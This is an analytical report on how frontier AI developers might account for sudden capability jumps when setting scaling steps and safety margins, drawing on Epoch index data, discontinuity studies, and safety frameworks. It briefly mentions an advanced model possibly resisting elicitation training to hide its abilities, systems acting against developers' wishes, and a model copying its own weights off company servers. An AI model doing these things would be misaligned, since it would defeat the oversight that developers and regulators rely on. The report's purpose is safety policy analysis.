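Plotted against time, o1 looks mostly like part of a lasting change in the growth rate. Epoch AI, which publishes the ECI, finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. It puts o1-mini at 136.6 on 12 September and o1 at 142.7 on 17 December, a gain of 6 points in 96 days, more than the 3.7 expected at the faster rate. Four months later, o3 scored 4.4 points higher than o1, close to the 4.6 expected at that rate. There may have been a small one-off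 gain with o1 on top of the faster growth, but the uncertainty in the o1-mini and o1 scores is large enough to account for it.

The date of the change is unclear. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI places a 90 per cent acceleration of the index in April 2024, five months before any reasoning model was available, and says only that it roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models. Growth in METR's measure of task length sped up by 40 per cent in October 2024. A developer who looked only at OpenAI's models would have had a different impression, because o1 scored 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o, more than a year of growth at the faster rate.

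### Which axis to count steps in

A policy should define steps by a quantity the developer controls and can measure before the new system exists. The ECI can't be that quantity, because nobody knows a model's score until after training it. It should instead be used to estimate c, on the other side of the inequality. Calendar time doesn't limit the size of a step, though a policy may still need a minimum wait between steps.

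Raw training compute meets both conditions, but a policy that counts only compute misses gains from better methods. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of public methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient, so if the two gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient. Absolute compute limits have the same problem. According to IT之家, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, many far less.

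The better unit is effective compute, which is raw compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. Infobae quotes Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown explaining that a multiplier of 4 means training the same model with a quarter of the compute, and that multipliers accumulate. A developer who doubles compute and adopts a method with a multiplier of 4 has increased effective compute eightfold. If each step is one doubling, this increase is three steps, and the policy should require an evaluation after each. The developer can estimate the multiplier from small training runs, as Patel and Han did, though it may differ at full scale.

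The count also has to include RL, or it would miss o1, as a count based on loss does. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, propose limiting all the compute a company uses to improve capabilities, and would rather count some harmless work than leave out work that speeds up AI progress. Inference compute needs its own ceiling, and evaluators should test the model at that ceiling, because a user who lets the model think a hundred times longer may get a much more capable system without any further training. When a developer introduces a training method that doesn't have a multiplier yet, such as reasoning training in 2024, the safest course is to make the method a separate step and hold everything else fixed.

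Loss is still a useful check on this accounting. A developer can measure it repeatedly during pretraining and stop the run partway. If the loss is much lower than the model's effective compute predicted, the model has probably gained from something the developer didn't count. An outsider would need a chart of loss against training compute to make this check, and Raschka would like to see one for OpenAI's models. Anthropic's published chart of its multipliers wouldn't be enough because, as Infobae notes, its vertical axis has no numbers.

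A weakness of effective compute is that the company whose progress it limits also estimates the multiplier. If the developer believes the multiplier is 4 and it is really 8, a planned doubling of effective compute is really two doublings, and the index in the running example rises by 8 points instead of the 4 the policy allowed for. Even an accurate estimate would not remove a true break in capability per unit of effective compute.

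## How often capability has jumped

The running example gives every step a 5 per cent chance of a capability jump. A developer would have to estimate the real figure from past progress, and Shah and colleagues make the fullest argument that it is low. Albanie, who worked mainly on that part of their paper, told Filan that some of the assumptions had long been implicit in Google DeepMind's research, and that writing them down made him ask what evidence supported them.

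Shah and colleagues argue that large jumps are rare across the history of technology, and that general AI capability, averaged over many tasks, has grown without them. Single tasks sometimes show a sudden gain, but almost never from chance level to above 90 per cent in one round of scaling. The most compelling reason they find that future AI might behave differently is a threshold effect, such as a level of coherence in reasoning that makes many abilities available at once. Prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning already work like this, since they help only models above a certain scale. But average scores with such prompts still rise smoothly, and other technologies have thresholds but don't jump often, so Shah and colleagues expect thresholds to have little effect.

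These claims concern jumps of very different sizes. A jump from 20 to 70 per cent on one dangerous task in a single step would be consistent with all of them and could still cross the danger threshold.

### The record of other technologies

Shah and colleagues give a general reason to expect few jumps wherever many people work hard to improve something. The work divides into separate streams. If the streams' contributions add up, their surprises partly cancel. For example, the total of a hundred equal, independent streams varies a tenth as much, relative to its size, as a single stream does. If the streams depend on one another, a breakthrough in one does less for overall progress because the others become bottlenecks.

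AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, from ship sizes to chess programs, for its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020). The researchers extended each trend at its past rate and calculated how many years early each new data point had arrived. For example, if a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been growing by 2 a year, a new value of 800 represents 100 years of progress in five, a discontinuity of 95 years. The researchers called a discontinuity large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if they judged that the new point lay clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

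Ten events met both conditions, among them the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic and the first nuclear weapons. Twelve of the 38 trends (32 per cent) contained at least one such discontinuity, and on average 1.4 per cent of the new data points in a trend were large and robust discontinuities. The group had picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so it treats its figures as a loose upper bound for technology in general. The forum post *a prior for technological discontinuities* separately found "big" discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies. Its author supposes that a third of those might also meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, which would be 8 per cent of technologies.

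If the 1.4 per cent applied to each step in the running example, the chance of at least one jump in four steps would fall from 18.5 to 5.5 per cent. But AI Impacts counted far bigger jumps than those that matter to a scaling policy. Even its smaller category includes only jumps of at least ten years of progress. On the ECI, ten years of progress would be 60 points at the slower rate of models without reasoning, which is 6 points a year. The record score has risen by only about 41 points since GPT-4. A jump could therefore take a model well past a danger threshold and still be much too small for AI Impacts to count.

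The study also measures progress against calendar time, while Shah and colleagues claim that progress is smooth relative to inputs. This difference partly helps their case. Grace (2020) notes in *Discontinuous progress in history* that the Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. Some of the jump in explosive power may therefore reflect a jump in spending, which is consistent with approximate continuity.

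A more serious gap is that AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* sets aside cases where a measure goes from zero to a positive number. It does so because every new product does this on some measure, such as the number of scooters of a new brand. This would exclude a dangerous ability that no earlier model had at all. AI Impacts replies that if a first appearance mattered much, it would also produce a jump in some broader measure that people already tracked, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. This is plausible for economic value but less so for an ability to do harm, which might not affect profits until someone used it.

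Shah and colleagues cite AI Impacts for the conclusion that the base rate is low. Their wording closely follows this second page, which rests on "around five" verified discontinuities of more than ten years of progress and describes the search as unfinished. After the group finished expanding the search, Grace wrote that discontinuities were "more common than I thought previously (though still not that common)". The study's two AI trends were smooth. Chess programs progressed so evenly that a point four years ahead of the trend stood out, and AlexNet, the image-recognition network that drew wide attention to deep learning in 2012, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend.

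Grace also found that discontinuities were more common in product features, which she describes as good things that aren't the main point of the activity, such as the size of a ship or a gun's rate of fire. Features averaged 4.6 discontinuities per trend, including the less certain ones, compared with 0.7 for all other measures. The argument about many streams of work applies to what AI developers are trying to improve, which is general usefulness. A dangerous ability may be a by-product, closer to the size of a ship than to the value of shipping, and so may jump more often.

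### Averages and single tasks

The evidence that AI capability grows smoothly comes mostly from averages. Shah and colleagues cite work by Owen, who predicted overall scores on two large collections of test questions after a tenfold increase in compute, with errors of up to 20 percentage points. Gadre and colleagues predicted a model's average error over 17 tasks to within 1 percentage point, using experiments that took a twentieth of the model's compute. Ruan and colleagues found that a single underlying factor, something like general competence, rose smoothly across five orders of magnitude of compute and many model families.

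Individual tasks can behave very differently from such averages. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed the data from Gadre and colleagues for each of 46 tasks separately. They checked whether each task's scores followed a straight line when plotted against a simple transformation of the pretraining loss, such as its exponential. If so, a developer can measure small models and extend the line to predict a large model's score. Only 18 tasks, or 39 per cent, followed such a line.

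Only some of the other 28 tasks showed jumps. On the rest, larger models did worse, scores rose and then fell, results were too noisy to show a clear pattern, or there was no trend. Lourie and colleagues reserve the word "breakthrough" for tasks where scores follow an S-shaped curve, staying flat, climbing steeply and then levelling off. They show these tasks in charts but don't give a rate of jumps, and the 61 per cent of tasks that were irregular isn't one. That figure shows how often a developer would have been wrong to assume that a simple line through small models' scores predicts a particular ability.

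A developer also can't safely assume that a trend from someone else's experiment will hold in its own. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used. On a test of common-sense questions, scores rose and fell with scale in one group's data and followed a clean line in the other's. The groups had used different model designs, prompts and numbers of answer choices. On a set of yes-or-no questions, one group's data seemed to have no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. A safety team that tested a similarly narrow range could wrongly conclude that an ability doesn't respond to scale.

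Shah and colleagues accept that performance on single tasks is often unpredictable, but argue that the surprises are seldom big enough to undermine their approach. On most tasks where researchers have reported a sudden gain, the gain was no more than 50 percentage points. They searched for cases where a model went from chance to above 90 per cent and found only a few. GPT-3 made such a jump on a set of arithmetic word problems, and GPT-4 did on Hindsight Neglect, a task from a contest that rewarded people for finding problems on which larger models do worse.

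Both leaps came with a roughly tenfold or larger increase in training compute. Under a policy with steps of 50 per cent, a tenfold increase takes almost six steps, so the developer would have tested several models in between, some of which might have had intermediate scores. This is a good argument for small steps, though neither case shows what those models would have scored.

The 90 per cent bar is harder to defend. Shah and colleagues chose it because the harms they worry about require a model to carry out complex plans, which takes reliable performance. That makes sense when a failure exposes the plan or uses up scarce materials, but someone attacking a computer system can often try again. If each attempt independently has a 30 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 97 per cent, so a jump from 0 to 30 per cent is already serious for harms like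 this.

Many of the studies also hold prompting methods and tools fixed. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that better tools and further training might reveal larger jumps. An outsider could discover such a technique after release, and every user would then gain abilities the developer had never tested.

### Training runs that differ only by chance

Researchers normally draw a scaling curve from one model at each size, which makes it hard to tell whether a sudden gain came from scale or luck. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, separated the two by repeating the same training run hundreds of times with different random seeds. A seed is a number that fixes the arbitrary choices in a run, such as the model's initial weights and the order of its training examples.

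In one study's main experiment, researchers trained small language models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then tested them on 40 digits. At many model sizes, some runs learned a method that worked on longer numbers, others almost completely failed to, and few fell in between. The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size. But anyone who trained only one model at each size could see a sudden breakthrough if a failed run at one size happened to precede a successful run at the next. On a similar counting task, one seed produced a curve with a sharp jump and another produced a nearly straight line.

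The results still fell into two groups when Zhao and colleagues scored each answer by the model's loss on its worst digit, which changes continuously, so pass-or-fail scoring didn't cause the split. Models with one layer never learned to add the longer numbers, however wide they were, and highly successful runs appeared suddenly once models had three layers. But this minimum size was well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

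Repeating the full training of a large model is too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues tested real language models by partly resetting a small published one, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters. They replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random values, then trained it further on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions, 80 times for each mixture. When questions made up 5 per cent of the mixture, most runs scored near zero because the models didn't answer in the required format. At 10 per cent, one group of runs stayed near zero and another scored at least 25 per cent, the score for guessing among four options. Above 20 per cent, all 80 runs scored around 25 per cent or higher. A model three times as large did so consistently with only 10 per cent questions.

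This is weaker evidence about frontier models than the addition experiment is about small ones. Most of each model's weights started out the same in every run, and the runs differed mainly in whether the model learned how to format an answer. The larger model's consistency also suggests that chance matters less once a model is well past the size an ability needs. Chance would therefore matter most for a dangerous ability that is just becoming possible.

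If frontier training does behave this way, a policy that counts only inputs can miss a jump. Suppose 30 per cent of training runs at the current scale would produce a dangerous ability. The developer trains one model, tests it and finds nothing. It then trains a replacement with the same compute and data, perhaps to fix an unrelated fault. The replacement does not count as a step under the policy, because no input has grown, but it has a 30 per cent chance of having the ability.

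One clean result reveals very little about that percentage. If 80 independent runs all fail, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that the chance of success is below 3.7 per cent. After a single failed run, it can rule out only chances above 95 per cent with the same confidence. A developer can afford 80 small runs but not 80 frontier runs, so it would have to estimate the chance at small scale and extrapolate. Zhao and colleagues recommend predicting both the probability that a run succeeds and the performance of a successful run. At a minimum, a replacement model should go through the full evaluation as if it were a new step.

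### Record scores on the Epoch index

In Epoch AI's 2026 tables, the record ECI score rises from 125.8 for GPT-4 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026. The record rose in 25 steps, with a median step of 1.2 points. The two largest steps, 5.9 and 6.1 points, were about five times the median, and both came during OpenAI's move to its o1 reasoning models. Together they account for 12 of the 41 points gained, or 29 per cent.

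If those two count as capability jumps, the rate is 2 in 25, or 8 per cent a step. At that rate, the chance of at least one jump in four steps in the running example would rise to 28 per cent. The 8 per cent figure is very uncertain, since its 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 1 to 26 per cent if the 25 steps were independent.

The steps don't look independent either. The two large ones were consecutive and had the same cause, a new way of training. Grace saw something similar in older technologies. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a fairly sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds for AI, a developer who has just seen one jump should expect the next step to be larger than usual too. The running example would then understate the risk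 after a jump, because it gives every step the same independent chance of one.

Another weakness of the series is that its steps depend on when models were released. If OpenAI had never released o1-mini, which came between the earlier record and o1, the tables would show a single step of 12 points. An extra release between o1-mini and o1 would have split the larger step in two. Epoch AI has also re-estimated some of the later scores by up to one point, almost as much as the median step, so the small steps are barely distinguishable from measurement error.

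Counting only records hides jumps as well. Suppose a company's best model is 10 points behind the leader and its next one is 1 point ahead. The company has gained 11 points in one step, but the record rises by only 1. The 11-point step is the one that matters for a scaling policy, because the company built its tests and safeguards around its previous model. The series therefore probably makes progress look smoother than it was for individual developers. Any estimate drawn from it of the chance of a step much larger than 6 points depends on the shape of the distribution's tail, which the section on heavy-tailed priors discusses.

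### From the average to one dangerous ability

A benchmark's average score can rise smoothly even if performance on every task jumps. In a benchmark of 46 tasks, the number Lourie and colleagues examined, raising one task from 10 to 90 per cent while the others stay the same lifts the average by only 1.7 points. If each task makes the same jump at a different scale, the average rises in 46 small, equal steps. A developer who watched only the average would see steady growth even when the score on a dangerous task jumped from 10 to 90 per cent.

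The evidence that averages rise smoothly therefore supports a limit on jumps in general capability, which is what Shah and colleagues mean by approximate continuity. It doesn't support the same limit for specific skills such as hacking or designing a pathogen. These skills can also grow at a different rate from general capability. In 2026, results on the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests exceeded their earlier trend, while the ECI stayed close to its own.

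Shah and colleagues reply that a jump in one narrow ability is usually tolerable because a real attack needs many abilities, and the ones that haven't jumped become bottlenecks. Suppose an attack has five parts, and a model succeeds at each of four parts 30 per cent of the time. If its success rate on the fifth rises from 10 to 90 per cent, the success rate of the whole attack rises only from 0.08 to 0.7 per cent. But if the model already succeeds at each of the other four 90 per cent of the time, the same jump raises the success rate of the whole attack from 7 to 59 per cent.

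The reply therefore becomes less convincing as models grow more capable overall. It also assumes that the model has to do everything itself. This may be true of a system acting against its developer's wishes, but a criminal who uses a model can supply some of the abilities it lacks. If a skilled attacker lacks only one ability, a jump in the model's capability in that area alone may be enough.

The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic shows how one last bottleneck can delay the effect of years of steady progress. Grace describes how aeroplanes became faster year after year, but ships held the record for the crossing until 1919 because aeroplanes couldn't fly the necessary 1,600 miles or so. By the time an aeroplane had the range, it was about four times as fast as the best passenger liner, and the record jumped by more than a century's worth of earlier progress.

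Intercontinental missiles did the same thing in 1957. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it must travel extremely fast to cross an ocean, and the first one to do so was bound to break the speed record by a wide margin. Grace points out that someone who had plotted rocket speeds separately from aeroplane speeds could have predicted this.

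## Safety margins

A developer can prepare for capability jumps by halting scaling further below the danger threshold. The safety margin, which companies often call a safety buffer, is the distance the developer keeps between a system's measured capability and that threshold. If the margin is wide enough, a system that jumps still ends up below the threshold. Choosing the width is hard because the margin has to cover several kinds of error, and past progress is a much better guide to some of them than to others.

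### Four allowances

We can write the margin as a sum:

margin = E + U + L·d + J

E is the limit on measurement error. U is capability the model has but the tests missed. L·d is ordinary growth during the next step, and J is an allowance for a jump during that step. The developer takes the step only if measured capability plus the whole margin is below D. The LoSBO rule from the first section is the special case in which U and J are zero.

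A developer can estimate E by repeating its tests and measuring how much the scores vary. Shah and colleagues mention larger test sets and many more samples from each model as ways to get finer scores. Using four times as many independent questions roughly halves the random error, but it doesn't help if the questions measure the wrong thing.

U depends on elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) recommends fine-tuning for this. People solve the test tasks, and the developer fine-tunes the model on their solutions. If the model still fails, it probably lacks the ability. But Clymer and colleagues warn that nobody understands well when this works. The model might be able to do the task in a way the demonstrations don't show, there might be too few demonstrations, or a sufficiently advanced model might resist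 the training.

The developer can check its elicitation by retesting models it evaluated a year or two ago, using today's tools and prompts, and recording how much their scores improve. If the largest gain was 5 points, then 5 is a reasonable starting value for U.

Ordinary growth comes from the trend, with something added for past misses such as the forecasting errors in the previous section.

In the running example, suppose E is 3 and U is 5. Adding ordinary growth of 4 points gives a total allowance of 12. The developer may take a step at 80, since 80 + 12 is 92, and another at 84. At 88 the sum is exactly 100, so scaling halts. Allowing for imperfect tests therefore leaves the developer with two of the four steps that the original rule permitted.

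Adding the allowances is cautious, because the errors will rarely all reach their limits at once. If E and U were independent, an engineer might combine them as √(3² + 5²), or about 5.8, instead of 8. But a jump can make elicitation worse, since the evaluators designed their tests for a weaker system, so the plain sum is safer here.

The developer can't estimate J from the same kind of data. If each step has a 5 per cent chance of a jump, the developer has a 36 per cent chance of seeing none in twenty steps. If it sees none, its trend line will look equally smooth whether jumps average 3 points or 30.

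A developer that has seen only one jump can't estimate the average jump size precisely. Suppose it knows that jump sizes follow an exponential distribution, and the jump it saw was 10 points. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the average jump then runs from about 2.7 to 395 points. More data on ordinary steps would improve the estimate of L but wouldn't narrow this interval. To choose J, the developer has to draw on other companies' models, other technologies or its own judgement.

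### How large the allowance for jumps has to be

The running example says only that jumps average 10 points. To calculate J we also need to know how often they are much larger than that. Under an exponential distribution, small jumps are the most common, and each extra 10 points makes a jump about 2.7 times rarer. The chance that a given step brings a jump larger than x points is

0.05 · e^(−x/10).

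If the developer will accept a probability q that a jump carries the system past the threshold in one step, it sets this expression equal to q and solves for x:

J = 10 · ln(0.05/q).

For q of 1 in 1,000, J is 10 · ln 50, or about 39 points. For 1 in 100,000, it is about 85. The first figure is not especially strict. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1 per cent as an example of an acceptable probability of catastrophe, and they mean the whole period in which a system is in use, whereas q applies to a single step. (Not every overshoot would end in catastrophe, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.)

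The system is at 80, which is 20 points from the threshold, so both rules require the developer to stop now, even if its tests are perfect. The developer should have stopped long ago. The table shows the risk in a single step from several starting points, assuming the full 4 points of ordinary growth and no testing error.

| Index before the step | Room left for a jump | Chance that a jump causes overshoot |
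|---|---|---|
| 92 | 4 | 1 in 30 |
| 88 | 8 | 1 in 45 |
| 84 | 12 | 1 in 66 |
| 80 | 16 | 1 in 99 |
| 56 | 40 | 1 in 1,100 |
| 10 | 86 | 1 in 109,000 |

The developer gives up progress to keep the margin. At 4 points a step, 39 points is nearly ten steps of ordinary growth, and 85 points is about 21. The original rule, which ignored jumps, let the developer continue to 96, but the 1-in-1,000 rule forbids any step from 57 or above.

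Alternatively, the developer can raise the threshold by finishing more safeguards. To take one step from 80, it would need safeguards that raise the threshold above 123 under the 1-in-1,000 rule, or above 169 under the stricter rule. It would have to build these safeguards without a system of that capability to test them on.

J depends less on how often jumps happen than on how large they are. The record scores on the Epoch index, discussed in the previous section, were consistent with a jump rate anywhere from about 1 to 26 per cent a step. Across that range, J for the 1-in-1,000 rule goes from 23 to 56 points. Doubling the average jump from 10 to 20 points doubles J from 39 to 78. With the 10-point average, making the target ten times stricter always adds 23 points, but only because the exponential distribution makes very large jumps so rare. With the heavy-tailed distributions in the next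 section, J rises much faster as the target gets stricter.

### What the developer gets for it

To set a safety margin, a developer needs to estimate how common and how large jumps are, but doesn't need to predict when one will come. The same margin protects against jumps whatever their cause, including a new training method, a lucky training run or a prompting technique that outsiders discover after release.

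Suppose a system at 50 gains 34 points in one step, 4 from ordinary growth and 30 from a jump. The next evaluation shows it at 84, and the developer halts while the system is still below the threshold and the existing safeguards are still adequate. If the system had started at 80, it would have reached 114, past the threshold, and the developer would have had to build the missing safeguards while already holding a dangerous system. Shah and colleagues think such crash efforts may be feasible for some surprises but call them expensive and unsustainable as a general strategy.

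Even a margin much smaller than 39 points is worth having. If the developer in the example follows the original rule from 80 until it halts, its total chance of overshoot is about 8 per cent. If it adds a jump allowance of only 4 points, it skips the last of its four steps and the total falls below 5 per cent. The last step before the threshold is the most dangerous, so the first few points of extra margin reduce the risk most.

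A margin also remains fairly effective if the developer underestimates how often jumps occur. If jumps are twice as common as expected, a 39-point allowance leaves a risk of 1 in 500 per step instead of 1 in 1,000. Underestimating the size of jumps increases the risk more. If jumps average 20 points instead of 10, the risk is about 1 in 140.

### Margins in safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. British regulators and companies use safety cases in several industries. Clymer and colleagues outlined what one for advanced AI might contain. The simplest argument they describe is inability, which is that the system couldn't cause a catastrophe even without restrictions. They recommend strengthening this argument with a margin of safety, by showing that the system is far from having the dangerous ability.

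To measure how far a model is from a dangerous capability, developers test it on component tasks and easier versions of the dangerous task. For a cyberattack, they might set a series of increasingly difficult exercises leading up to an unaided attack on a real target. If the model can do only the easier ones, the margin is the difference in difficulty between the hardest exercise it passes and the real attack. Pass-or-fail scoring on the real attack alone wouldn't show how close the model is. To convert the margin into a number of scaling steps, the developer has to know how fast models move up the series, and a jump could take a model past several exercises at once.

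Clymer and colleagues want the margin mainly to cover changes that happen after testing. A model that learns during use might pick up knowledge it lacked from hundreds of conversations with biologists. Users might also find better scaffolding, the software and prompting built around a model to help it do more. Chain-of-thought prompting was a breakthrough of this kind. In this report's terms, their margin mostly consists of U and the part of J that comes from new elicitation techniques. Their proposal addresses whether to deploy a given system, though they say a developer could adapt it to decisions about further training.

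Clymer and colleagues rate inability arguments as potentially strong but unlikely to last. A system that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some dangerous abilities, leaving no margin below the threshold. The developer would then have to argue that its safeguards hold. Safeguards can also have a margin, and the paper gives the example of GPT-4, which appeared far from able to copy its own weights out of the company's servers.

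### The margin in the EU's Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to meet them. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code on large-scale risks, explicitly requires companies that sign to set criteria for acceptable risk and apply them to each risk they identify, "incorporating a safety margin".

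The Code specifies that the margin will "be appropriate for the systemic risk" and will take into account "potential limitations, changes, and uncertainties" in three areas. The first is the sources of risk, which can change if, for example, capabilities improve after the assessment. The second is the assessment itself, including under-elicitation and the past accuracy of similar assessments. The third is the effectiveness of safeguards, which someone might circumvent, switch off or subvert.

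The first two areas roughly correspond to the four allowances. Under-elicitation is U, and the accuracy of past assessments is evidence for both E and U. Capability improvements after the assessment include ordinary growth, and a company could also count jumps there, although the definition doesn't mention them. Signatories recognise in one of the Code's recitals that they should extrapolate current research and development trajectories when identifying risks. This gives them a figure for ordinary growth but not for J.

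The sum above leaves out safeguard failures because they lower the threshold rather than raise capability. Suppose a developer finishes a set of safeguards, raises its threshold from 100 to 130 and scales to 110. If someone finds a way around the safeguards, the threshold drops back to 100 and the system is over it, though it has gained no new ability. A developer that relies on safeguards to keep scaling should therefore add an allowance for such failures.

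The European Commission leaves the size of the margin to each company. Before putting a model on the market, signatories must send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies their conclusion that its risks are acceptable, gives details of the margins and describes the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. They may continue developing a model only if its risks are acceptable, and they must act in advance if they can foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable. An official reading the report could ask what size of jump the company had assumed and why.

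### Margins in company frameworks

Many AI companies have published safety frameworks that describe how they intend to identify and limit catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of these frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They argue that thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous capabilities could appear unexpectedly.

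To calculate such a margin, an outsider would need a measurable threshold and an acceptable probability of crossing it. The frameworks rarely provide either. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10 per cent or lower for quantitative thresholds, often because they used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without specifying an amount. None stated its risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI came closer than most by putting rough numbers on severe harm (thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars), but Stelling and colleagues found it unclear what probability of such harm the company would accept.

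Google DeepMind's framework has become less precise. Version 2 described a dangerous acceleration of AI research relative to progress in 2020–2024 and gave a doubling as an example. Version 3 uses "historical rates" as the baseline and gives no figure. A company can promise to stop well short of such a threshold, but outsiders can't tell how large that margin is.

The company also has to stop development when its safety margin runs out. Of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues graded, eight scored 25 per cent or lower for a clear commitment to halt development if their safeguards prove insufficient, and the other four scored only 50 per cent. Stelling and colleagues caution that they graded public documents, and a company's internal procedures may be stricter.

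### When a margin becomes too expensive

Shah and colleagues argue that the less predictable AI progress is, the wider the margins have to be. If progress were completely unpredictable, they write, it would be "economically infeasible" to protect adequately against possible increases in capability. This is one reason their approach relies on approximate continuity.

In the running example, jumps averaging only 25 points would be enough to reach that point. The 1-in-1,000 rule would require a margin of 98 points for jumps alone. With another 4 points for ordinary growth, the rule would forbid a step even for a system that scored 0.

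The argument explains why Google DeepMind needs progress to be fairly predictable, but the evidence that progress is predictable comes from the record discussed in the previous section. If that record is misleading, the company would have no practical way to scale with adequate protection. Someone more worried about the harm than about the lost benefits could accept the whole argument and conclude that the company should stop scaling.

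Whether a margin is worth its cost also depends on how much of the potential damage the decision-maker counts. Suppose an overshoot would cause $500 billion of damage. One step from 80 has a 1 per cent chance of overshoot, so its expected damage is $5 billion. If the step is worth $2 billion to the developer, and the developer would pay for only a tenth of any damage, it takes the step because its gain exceeds its expected loss of $0.5 billion. Someone who weighed the same $2 billion gain against the full $5 billion of expected damage would refuse.

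Waiting, though, delays benefits to the public. Shah and colleagues count faster science, better healthcare and wider access to education among the benefits of general AI, and they cite an estimate that spending on innovation returns at least $4 to society for every $1 spent. If the step in the example were worth $4 to society for every $1 it earned the developer, its total value would be $8 billion, and it would be worth taking even after counting all the damage. The answer changes again with a stricter view of the harm, or with a system at 92 instead of 80. A developer that calls a wide margin infeasible should therefore say which costs and benefits it has counted.

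### One cautious developer among several

Suppose six developers each have a system at 80. Five follow the original rule, which makes no allowance for jumps, and the sixth adopts the 1-in-1,000 rule and halts immediately. Each of the five has about an 8 per cent chance of overshooting before its rule requires it to stop. If their jumps are independent, the chance that at least one overshoots is about 33 per cent. It would have been 39 per cent if the sixth had also continued under the original rule.

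The cautious developer makes everyone somewhat safer but bears the whole burden itself. If the invented index rose as fast as the Epoch index, by 14 points a year, the 39-point allowance would equal nearly three years of progress. Customers and researchers may leave for the other five developers, giving them more money and staff for scaling. If all the developers adopt the same new training method, their jumps are likely to coincide, so one developer's restraint does even less to prevent the first overshoot.

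Stelling and colleagues found "marginal risk" clauses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks, which let each company judge its safeguards partly by what competitors do. Under Anthropic's clause, if another developer had already built a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements on the grounds that its contribution to the risk would be small. Google DeepMind added a similar provision for deployment decisions in version 3 of its framework. Anthropic has since removed its commitments to pause unilaterally, and Stelling and colleagues credit it with explaining the change publicly and at length.

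The reasoning behind these clauses is sound in some cases. If criminals can already use a rival's model to attack power stations, a second model with the same ability adds less danger. The reasoning is much weaker for developers that are still approaching the threshold. In the example, nobody has crossed it yet, and the sixth developer's decision to continue would raise the chance of an overshoot by more than 5 percentage points. If each company narrows its margin because the others lack one, all six end up with none. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry in this way.

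Shah and colleagues also fear a race to the bottom on safety, and they call for broader agreement on standards. A margin required of every developer would be easier to accept, since all would halt at the same distance from the threshold and none would fall behind. Such a standard would need a common way of measuring capability, and either a fixed distance or an agreed jump size and acceptable risk from which to calculate one. The EU's Code doesn't set such a standard, so a company under pressure from faster rivals can still decide that a narrow margin is "appropriate".

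## Heavy-tailed priors on the size of the next step

The 39-point allowance for jumps assumed an exponential distribution, under which very large jumps are extremely rare. A developer who doubts that assumption can adopt a heavy-tailed prior, a belief about step sizes that makes very large steps much more likely. This changes the allowance by a few points at modest safety levels, but at strict levels it can make the allowance many times larger than the distance from 0 to the danger threshold.

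### Thin and heavy tails

The tail of a distribution is the part far from its ordinary values. Adult heights have thin tails, since nobody is three times as tall as the average, but earthquake sizes have a heavy tail. Chicago Policy Review's *Once In A Centillion Years* describes the Japanese earthquake of March 2011 as six times larger than any the country had measured before. If earthquake sizes varied as heights do, breaking the record by that much would be practically impossible.

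Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, calls a tail fat, thick or heavy if its probability falls towards zero more slowly than exponentially. By this definition, the bell curve and the exponential distribution have thin tails. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, notes that no definition is generally accepted, and that one classification reserves the term for power laws.

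Two distributions can give similar probabilities for fairly unusual events but very different ones for extreme events. Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, compares an exponential and a heavy-tailed distribution for global warming by the end of the century. Both give about a 10 per cent chance of at least 4.5°C. The chance of at least 10°C is 0.67 per cent under the exponential distribution and 4.1 per cent under the heavy-tailed one. For at least 20°C, the chances are 0.0045 and 1.7 per cent, a ratio of almost 400.

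### Three forms for the prior

Suppose ordinary gains follow a bell curve, and the developer knows their average but has to estimate their spread from past steps. Its forecast for the next step must then average over every spread consistent with those steps, including some large ones. This gives a Student-t distribution, which looks much like a bell curve in the middle but has heavy tails.

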